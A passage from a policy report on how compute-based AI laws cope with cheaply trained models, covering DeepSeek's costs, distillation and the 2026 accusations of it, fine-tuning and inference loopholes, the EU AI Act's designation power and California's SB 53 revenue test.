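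Amodei also had a stake in the argument, since he runs a competitor and was defending American restrictions on chip exports to China. But he knew what his own model had cost, unlike the people repeating the one-fiftieth figure, and other analysts came to similar conclusions. Patel and colleagues remarked that GPT-4o was already seven months old when V3 matched it, and they expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025. They did credit DeepSeek with being the first to reach V3's combination of cost and capability. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes that V3 still follows the earlier scaling laws.

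An expected fall in costs is worse for a law with a fixed threshold than a single breakthrough by one laboratory, because other developers might have taken years to match the breakthrough, while a trend reaches all of them. At Amodei's rate, a capability that costs 100 million dollars today would cost about 25 million after one year and 6 million after two. He expected the leading companies to spend these savings on better models, so the frontier would stay expensive, but the cost of matching older capabilities would still fall below a fixed threshold.

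Amodei thought R1 was a different case. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 could bring very large gains, and he thought this was why several companies could suddenly produce good reasoning models. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised their spending on the technique to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### DeepSeek's later models

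DeepSeek was still competitive when it released its two V4 models in 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimates from benchmark scores that the larger model, V4-Pro, trails the best models in reasoning by three to six months.

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion work on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion. The Commission's formula gives these totals for the main runs, and the last column prices them at the 1.6 dollars per 10^18 FLOP that V3's main run works out at:

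| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Rough cost at V3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $16 million |

The costs for V4 are rough guesses, because DeepSeek's chips, software and prices have probably all changed since V3.

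V4-Pro's estimated training compute is within 3% of the European threshold of 10^25 operations before any post-training. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model in each of several fields with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one model. If that took at least as large a share of the total compute as R1's training did, V4-Pro is above the threshold. The formula is too approximate to show whether it is, and the 30% error that the Commission allows is wide enough to put the total on either side. V4-Pro is still at about a tenth of the American threshold.

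Amodei's two predictions fit this table fairly well. DeepSeek used part of its efficiency gains for a larger run, with about three times V3's compute. V4-Flash shows the fall in cost more directly. It used about a quarter less compute than V3, but its base model beat that of V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests.

The pattern continued in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the new model's base version performs as well as V4-Pro's while using far fewer parameters per token. If DeepSeek trained it on a similar amount of text, the compute needed to train a model of V4-Pro's quality fell from near the European threshold to well below it within months. The evidence again comes from DeepSeek's internal tests.

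### What a small firm could copy

DeepSeek had few employees and a cheap final training run, but it also had money from High-Flyer, a fund that had bought 10,000 chips in 2021, before the American export restrictions and two years before DeepSeek existed as a company. Many people still treated DeepSeek as proof that a start-up could now build a frontier model for a few million dollars. A firm with 5.6 million dollars and no laboratory could have paid for V3's final run, but it would have needed someone to tell it exactly what to run.

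DeepSeek is therefore not the kind of small developer that size-based exemptions are meant to protect. On SemiAnalysis's estimates, it might have met Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested threshold of 1 billion dollars a year in research spending, depending on how much of its spending counts as research and over how many years it was spread. It would have fallen far below a threshold based on the compute or cost of a single training run. The case is strong evidence that a model trained with little compute can be capable, and weaker evidence that small firms can reach the frontier on their own.

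R1 is more relevant to small firms. They do not have to repeat V3's training run, because DeepSeek gives the finished model away and has published the method that turned it into a reasoning model. At DeepSeek's prices, the chip time for that step cost 294,000 dollars, though a less experienced team would probably need several attempts. R1's additional training cost about a thirty-fourth of the 10 million dollars in the threshold that California's vetoed bill set for fine-tuned copies. If the chips ran at half of their 16-bit peak speed, it also used less than a hundredth of the operations in that threshold.

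## 2025 to 2026: distillation and other ways to get capability from a small training run

A firm can get a reasoning model without repeating R1's reinforcement learning. It can train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, or let a modest model compute for longer on each question. All three methods add capability while adding little or nothing to the training compute that the laws count.

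### Two forms of distillation

Distillation began as a way of shrinking a model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, described the original form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), working mostly on image and speech recognition. In this form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. For a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. The model gives each token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

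$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 3 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%, so the student sees little beyond the teacher's first choice. At T = 4 they are 51%, 31% and 19%, and the student can also see which of the wrong tokens the teacher considers nearly right. The student then trains to reduce this loss:

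$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q(1)\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p(T),\,q(T)\big)$$

Here p is the teacher's set of probabilities, q is the student's, and y is the correct token. H is the cross-entropy, which gets smaller as the student's probabilities approach the target. α sets the weight given to the teacher relative to the correct token, and the factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperature.

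In the second form, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. The text contains only the tokens the teacher chose, not the probabilities of the others. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes this as a common way to produce training data and notes that big companies also distil their own models. For example, Google makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

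Matching the teacher's probabilities requires its full scores, so the developer has to own the teacher or download it. A paid service returns text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so a firm that relies on one is in practice limited to training on the teacher's text, which requires only an ordinary account.

### How much comes from the teacher

DeepSeek published a fairly clean test of the second form along with R1. It took six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family and fine-tuned each on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning. It reported these scores on the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each:

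| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The six students had the same teacher and the same examples, so the differences between them come from the base models. The smallest student scored only somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. The 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on science but not on mathematics, presumably because the two had learned different things before they were trained on R1's examples.

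DeepSeek also tested how much the teacher contributed. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on the AIME. The base scored 72.6% when trained on R1's examples instead. This is only one comparison, and a longer or better-tuned reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap, but it suggests that a small developer gains much more from a good teacher than from copying the teacher's training method.

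The s1 experiment needed far less data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), collected about 59,000 questions, removed those that Qwen models could already solve, and chose 1,000 hard and varied ones. A Gemini reasoning model wrote out its reasoning and answer for each. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is about $14 of chip time at $2 per chip-hour. The model's score on the AIME, a math competition exam, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

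That gain is less precise than it looks, because the 2024 AIME had only 30 problems and the model went from solving 8 to solving 15. Training on a thousand randomly chosen examples instead got it to 11, and training on all 59,000 got it to 16. A thousand examples are far too few to teach much mathematics, so the Qwen model probably already had most of the knowledge and learned from the examples to work at length before answering. The 14 dollars covered only this last step of training. Alibaba had already used up to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model, by the Commission's formula and Alibaba's figure of up to 18 trillion training tokens.

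Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues had already found limits to this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged the results about as good as ChatGPT's. Targeted tests showed that the fine-tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's style but gained little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than additional imitation. The later reasoning results are consistent with this, since the strong student models all started from strong base models. In 2026 Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

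### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, American developers accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. OpenAI wrote to a House committee on 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work and that of other American developers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim in the letter that Chinese developers had moved from collecting written-out reasoning to using longer pipelines that also generate, clean and rank training data. Google reported the same month that its intellectual property had been stolen, but according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, it did not say by whom.

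Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, is the most detailed account. Anthropic says three firms made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says the firms concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and reasoning, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

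How much 16 million exchanges could contribute depends on whether they were used in pre-training or post-training. At an assumed average of 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text in V3's main training run. In post-training they would be substantial, about twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges would be less than a fifth of the number used for R1, but s1 needed only 1,000 examples. We therefore can't tell from the number of exchanges how much any of the three firms gained.

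The three accused firms said little. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked all of them for comment and that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's letter. Mint reported no public response from any of the three. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. It told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web text used to train V3 probably contained AI-written pages.

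In June, Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba for what it called the largest distillation campaign against it. The state-run Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) included no reply from Alibaba but quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported a new complaint by OpenAI about Moonshot.

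Toner considers the evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models strong, but she told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She gave at least equal weight to their own innovation and to other ways secrets leave American companies. Anthropic claims that the Chinese firms' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it makes the claim while arguing for tighter chip export controls, a policy it has long supported. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) is more telling because it argues for sanctions yet concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

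### The American response

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation. He promised to share intelligence with American developers, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He also conceded that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026). According to the memorandum, these models seem comparable only "on select benchmarks", but they cost a fraction as much.

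This concession fits the 2023 findings about style and substance, and it complicates any law that measures capability by benchmark scores. Under the capability clause that Wiener removed from SB 1047, a student model could have qualified by matching a stronger model on common benchmarks, even if it was weaker at everything else. The memorandum leaves open how much weaker these students are and in which fields.

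The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, was introduced the same month. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, through queries that break the owner's access controls, use fraudulent credentials or violate terms that forbid such training. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign firms that do this. It would publish their names and decide whether to add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. The president could also freeze their American assets.

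The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, after moving the main responsibility from the State Department to the Commerce Department, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. IAPS wants the bill to go further and criticises the memorandum for omitting the legal powers the government would use against distillers. The Center for Data Innovation wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

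H.R. 8283 would protect the owner of the teacher model but do almost nothing about a dangerous student model. It would not require tests or reports for any distilled model, and it covers only foreign entities. An American start-up that broke a provider's terms in the same way would face a contract dispute. The bill also applies only to closed models, so it would not reach anyone who distils an open-weight model such as R1.

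### Should a student's total include the teacher's compute?

By the Commission's formula, a hypothetical student model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about two operations per parameter, so this would add 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The student's total could then be anywhere from about a quarter of the European threshold to about twenty times the threshold, depending on whether a regulator also counts the compute used to generate the tokens and train the teacher.

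The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published counting guidelines in 2024. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, the Forum would count only end-to-end training and exclude recomputation and discarded branches. That would presumably leave out the teacher altogether. *Practical Principles* would instead count everything a developer spends on a project, including a teacher it trains and the queries it buys, but would exempt the compute behind open resources that other people give away. For the invented student, the two rules give these totals:

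| Source of the teacher | Forum's rule, as its critics describe it | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained it for the project | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.04 × 10^26 |
| A competitor sells access to it | 2.7 × 10^24 | About 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Somebody else released it openly | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The stricter rule makes a large difference only in the first row. A developer that can train a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is almost certainly a large company, and the teacher would already be above every threshold. A small firm will be in one of the other rows, where neither rule counts the teacher's training compute toward its total. Counting the teacher therefore prevents large companies from presenting their small models as cheap, but it does not bring small developers' distilled models under the law.

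*Practical Principles* stops there because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind every open model, and because a free model already gives everyone its level of capability. It suggests counting a developer's own open releases from roughly the previous six months, so that a firm can't release a half-finished model and then subtract its compute. For purchased answers it allows estimates, because the buyer usually doesn't know how much compute the seller used. The buyer does know the price, which is one of the paper's arguments for a separate cost threshold. At a hypothetical price of 10 dollars per million tokens, the trillion tokens would cost 10 million dollars, more than twice what the student's own training would cost at V3's rate.

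Its main example is less persuasive. It argues that DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 was misleading because V3 had learned from R1, whose cost DeepSeek had not reported. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so V3's total already included most of the compute used to make R1, and by DeepSeek's later figures the rest was small.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose a way to account for distillation without knowing the teacher's training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, they estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten, and they want regulators to allow for that saving when calculating a student's total. With the full tenfold adjustment, the hypothetical student would count as 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold but still well below the American ones. A university's student model trained with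 just over 10^24 FLOP would also exceed the European threshold. New York's legislature took a narrower approach and included distillation from a frontier model in its definition.

### Building on somebody else's model

Fine-tuning raises a similar question without a teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who wants to improve on a model just below a threshold. Training a new model would cross the threshold, but further training of the old one might not if the law does not count fine-tuning. Biden's executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. They found that fine-tuning measurably improved general performance, by about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the original training compute, and they proposed counting it toward the threshold when it uses more than 15%.

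The 15% threshold is based on the kinds of fine-tuning common before 2025, which mostly taught models to follow instructions or adapted them to one subject. R1 appeared within weeks, and turning V3 into R1 had added only about 5% to the chip-hours. The fine-tuning for s1 took around 10^19 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed, or about 1/300,000 of the compute used to train its base model. Both would be exempt under the 15% threshold and under the European Commission's threshold for modified models, which is a third of the original compute.

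R1 and s1 stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the Commission's formula even when the compute for their base models, V3 and Qwen, is included. A developer can also add parameters to a trained model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76% of the compute. At 76%, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP from scratch would need only 2.4 × 10^25. They warn that such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings.

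### More computation per answer

A developer can also leave the training total alone and spend the compute when the model answers, which researchers call inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break compute thresholds altogether. He cites research in which ten times more inference improved performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, and suggests this rule of thumb:

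$$\text{effective scale} = \log_{10}(\text{training FLOP}) + 0.7 \times \log_{10}(\text{inference multiplier})$$

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal inference. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The range he cites gives results from 10^26, which is the American threshold, to 10^28. Pistillo and Villalobos report a similar tradeoff, in which 100 to 1,000 times more inference reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100.

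Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau where more inference stops helping. Adding the word "Wait" each time the s1 model tried to finish made it continue and raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, but the gains levelled off after about six repetitions. Ord expected the plateaus to come later, since OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Long computation also helps mainly with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

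The cost also moves from the developer to whoever asks the question. If a normal answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the inference costs 100 dollars. A company could not serve millions of customers at that price, but someone who needed a single dangerous answer could pay it. Ord thinks the higher running cost would make open-weight models less attractive and less dangerous overall, and perhaps leave more room for smaller companies. He seems right about the danger when misuse requires a lot of computation, but much less so when it depends on solving one hard problem.

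Developers can also train a model on the results of heavy inference. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program used its network to search through thousands of continuations, then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. Repeating this made the program much stronger without a human teacher. A language-model developer could similarly let its model work for a long time on hard problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. The Commission would count the compute that produced those solutions, while a rule that covers only the final training run would not.

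The laws have no comparable rule for inference, the computation a model does when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. Ord points out that adding inference to the threshold would be awkward because the total would then depend on how people use the model. The same model could be exempt for one customer and covered for another.

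Ord's tentative fix would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above a lower line, such as 10^24, whose developer trained it to benefit from heavy inference. He admits that this rule is more complicated and less clear-cut. Training a model to reason at length is also now routine and can cost very little, so in practice the threshold for most new language models would be close to 10^24. V3 itself would be exempt and R1 would be covered, as Ord intended. The law would also cover s1 if the base model's compute counted, and s1's developers would then have the same duties as a frontier company after spending 14 dollars on chip time.

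## 2025 to 2026: the European Union's threshold with a power to designate smaller models

The European Union's AI Act sets a single threshold of 10^25 FLOP for its top tier, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also move individual models below it into that tier. This lets the Act reach capable models trained with little compute. Small developers don't have to test for dangerous capabilities unless their model is in the top tier, so in practice the system depends on the Commission to find dangerous small models.

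### Who is in the top tier

The two main provisions of the AI Act are *Article 51* and *Article 52*, which the European Commission publishes online with the July 2026 amendments included. The Act puts a general-purpose model in the top tier, "with systemic risk", if the model has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

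On paper, the first condition depends on a model's capabilities. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission explains that a model enters the top tier as soon as it meets the condition. But until the Commission adopts benchmarks for high-impact capabilities, only a compute threshold obliges a developer to notify it. A start-up whose cheaply trained model matched the most capable models would therefore have all the duties of the top tier, but it would have no official test to check this and no obligation to tell the Commission.

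A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run. With the notification, a developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. Citing safety measures doesn't help, because the Commission thinks a model still has the risk that its safeguards reduce.

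The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the number of registered users. Parameters and compute would tend to count against designating a cheaply trained model, while the number of users could count in favour.

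| Situation | When the duties begin | How the developer can contest them |
|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^25 FLOP, developer notifies | When the model meets the threshold | Arguments sent with the notification; the duties apply in the meantime |
| Model above 10^25 FLOP, developer stays silent | Same, and the Commission can also fine the developer | No special procedure in Article 52 |
| Model below 10^25 FLOP, Commission designates it | When the Commission informs the developer | A request for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |

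Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the developer is free of the top-tier duties from that day, but must notify again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission stresses that the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the most advanced models improve. This makes rebuttal easier over time. A start-up that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP long after the leading companies have moved to much larger runs can probably show that its model is behind theirs.

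The same moving standard makes designation harder. If the best models of 2025 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and a small firm matched them in 2027 with a cheap training run, the help would be just as dangerous. But the firm's model would no longer match the most advanced ones, and designation requires capabilities or impact equivalent to theirs. The Commission has some flexibility, since it also expects the standard to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", and it could argue that the model's impact is equivalent even if its capabilities are not. Still, the wording fits a small firm that catches up with the most advanced models much better than one that is a year or two behind, and falling training costs will produce many more of the second kind.

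### Ordinary models and modified models

Below the top tier, the Act places lighter duties on developers of all general-purpose models. The legal definition of these models is vague ("displays significant generality"), so the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. At the cost per FLOP of V3's main training run, 10^23 FLOP costs about 160,000 dollars, so the duties cover many small firms.

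According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP. It raised the figure to 10^23 because its examples of models below that level came from universities and non-profits that had trained them only for research. The figure is only indicative, so the definition excludes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess and includes an unusually capable model below 10^23.

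Developers in this tier have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties don't include testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is also excused from most of the documentation, so the Commission may know least about the models that are hardest to withdraw. But anyone, including the Commission, can download such a model and test it.

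Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the legal provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Its ordinary duties then cover only the modification. If the original was in the top tier, however, the modified version is too, and the firm has to notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large and calls the rule forward-looking.

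DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours to develop R1 and R1-Zero from V3, far less than a third of V3's own chip-hours, which is about 929,000. Chip-hours are only a rough substitute for operations, but by this measure another firm could have done the same work on V3 six times without crossing the line and becoming the provider.

Whether a modification makes a firm a provider also depends on what the original developer published. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. If DeepSeek's chips ran at half their 16-bit peak speed, the work on R1 took about 2.6 × 10^23, which is well below a third of V3's total but about eight times the fallback threshold. A firm that did the same work on V3 could therefore become a provider only if it couldn't find out or estimate V3's compute.

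A more serious gap lies just below the top tier. By the Commission's formula, training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If another firm continued the training with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25, above the threshold, because the Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on. But the second firm would not normally be the provider, because it would have added less than a third of V4-Pro's compute. DeepSeek would not be responsible for the change either, because the Commission ties a developer's duties to its own work on a model and work done on its behalf. Nobody would then owe the top-tier duties for the new model. The Commission could step in, since the one-third rule is only indicative, but only if it learned of the model.

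### The Commission's response to DeepSeek

In the spring of 2025, Pinsent Masons asked the Commission what DeepSeek meant for the threshold. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that many models were probably already above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He added that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it, which is close to the wording of the Act's Recital 111.

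Regnier's two developments would require opposite changes to the threshold. By CSIS's count of May 2026, raising it to 10^26 would leave three models in the top tier instead of about eighteen. Covering V3 would mean lowering it to about 3 × 10^24, which would also cover many unremarkable models. Pinsent Masons thought that an increase would fit the EU's wish to cut regulation, and that the Commission would very likely consider designating DeepSeek's model whatever its compute. A power to designate individual models is the more sensible answer, because it lets the Commission raise the threshold and still cover efficient models.

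The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and Article 51 instructs it to do so whenever the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. Yet the threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026, a year and a half after R1.

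Outside researchers have gone further. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced six studies commissioned by its Joint Research Centre, the in-house science service, on subjects such as compute thresholds and modified models. They don't necessarily reflect the Commission's views. The study closest to the DeepSeek problem is by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. As the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* summarises it, their method has four steps:

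1. Experts choose a varied set of benchmarks of general ability, such as GPQA for science and HumanEval for programming.
2. Principal component analysis sets a weight for each benchmark. This technique finds the weighted sum on which the tested models differ most. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the sum mostly measures general ability.
3. The regulator chooses a reference model, whose result becomes the threshold.
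4. Because models improve quickly, the process is repeated every six months.

A small firm could probably run public benchmarks like these cheaply, and a model would gain no advantage from having been trained with little compute. But the third step largely determines the outcome, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the regulator as a matter of law, policy and risk. General ability is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a model specialised in biology could be dangerous despite scoring badly on mathematics and programming.

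Another of the studies proposes measuring a model's reach, meaning how many people use it, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach makes sense as a measure of harms that grow with the number of users, such as influence on public opinion, and it would probably catch a popular app like DeepSeek's. It is much less useful for assessing the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, where one skilled user may be enough. Reach is also hard to measure for open-weight models, because the developer can't see who runs them.

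### What small firms are spared

The Act does not exempt small companies from the top-tier duties, because unlike the American state laws it has no revenue test for frontier models. A start-up with a top-tier model has to evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks. The open-source exemption also ends once a model is in the top tier. At V3's rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about 16 million dollars, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

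The existing relief mostly concerns time and paperwork. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, including V3 and R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission also promised to give "particular consideration" to companies releasing their first top-tier model, and to take into account that outside testers are still few and use inconsistent methods.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A small firm that signs can follow a ready-made set of measures, and the Commission will mainly check whether it does. A firm that doesn't sign has to explain its own approach, for example by comparing it with the code, and can expect more requests for information. Signing may therefore save a small firm a lot of legal work, but it doesn't change the firm's duties.

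The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives small firms more help, almost all of it for "high-risk AI systems". These are products and uses such as AI in medical devices, which the AI Act regulates separately from general-purpose models. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler quality-management rules, and the reform extends simplified technical documentation to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. It does not amend the AI Act's articles on systemic risk or Annex XIII.

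The difference is clearest in the fines. For many breaches of the rules on AI systems, the Omnibus caps a small mid-cap's fine at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, "whichever is lower". For general-purpose models, the maximum is still 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies to any company with a turnover below 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 million euros could in principle be fined 15 million, or 75% of its turnover, whereas 3% would be 600,000 euros. The Commission could impose much less, and following the code can count in a company's favour. Even so, the maximum is largest relative to turnover for the smallest firms, which size-based exemptions are meant to protect.

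### An untested power

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since 2 August 2025, but its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. During the first year, the Commission would have had to base a designation on public information, its own tests of downloadable models or the developer's cooperation.

The Act, the guidelines and the Omnibus contain no example of a designation below 10^25 or of a successful rebuttal. A designation should be easy to confirm, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection. A successful rebuttal would be harder to trace, because the article does not require the Commission to list the models it has released from the top tier.

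Without published decisions, nobody outside the Commission can say how close to the frontier a cheap model must be for the Commission to designate it, or what evidence is enough. The guidelines don't settle this, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that disagreed with the Commission about what "equivalent" means could take it to court.

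Speed may be the bigger problem. Designation normally comes after release, since developers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission in advance. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, a late decision can still be useful, because the developer can add safeguards for every user at once. If the model is open-weight, people who have already downloaded it would keep their copies even if the Commission ordered a recall and the developer complied.

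## 2025 to 2026: California, New York and Illinois add a revenue test

Unlike the European Union, California, New York and Illinois impose the heavier duties only on developers that exceed both 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York also give no official the European Commission's power to move an individual model into the regulated group.

Requiring both conditions combines the gaps of both tests, because a giant's small models and a start-up's huge one both escape the heavier duties.

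### How SB 53 got its revenue line

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group, which published its report in June 2025. Senator Wiener built SB 53 on the group's recommendations. The new bill was narrower than SB 1047 and would require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to meet any particular standard. In early July it had no revenue test and defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (the bill's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a minimum of 100 million dollars in annual revenue. According to the committee's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), the purpose was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

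Under the July text, a large developer's duties covered all its foundation models, including small ones. If it left any out of its safety protocol, it had to explain why. The Attorney General could also update the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027. Wiener defended this flexibility at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, saying the technology was still evolving.

The July text did not let the Attorney General extend coverage to poorly funded developers or developers well behind the frontier, which would have required a new law. If the Attorney General found that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the text required a prompt report to the legislature with a proposal for dealing with it.

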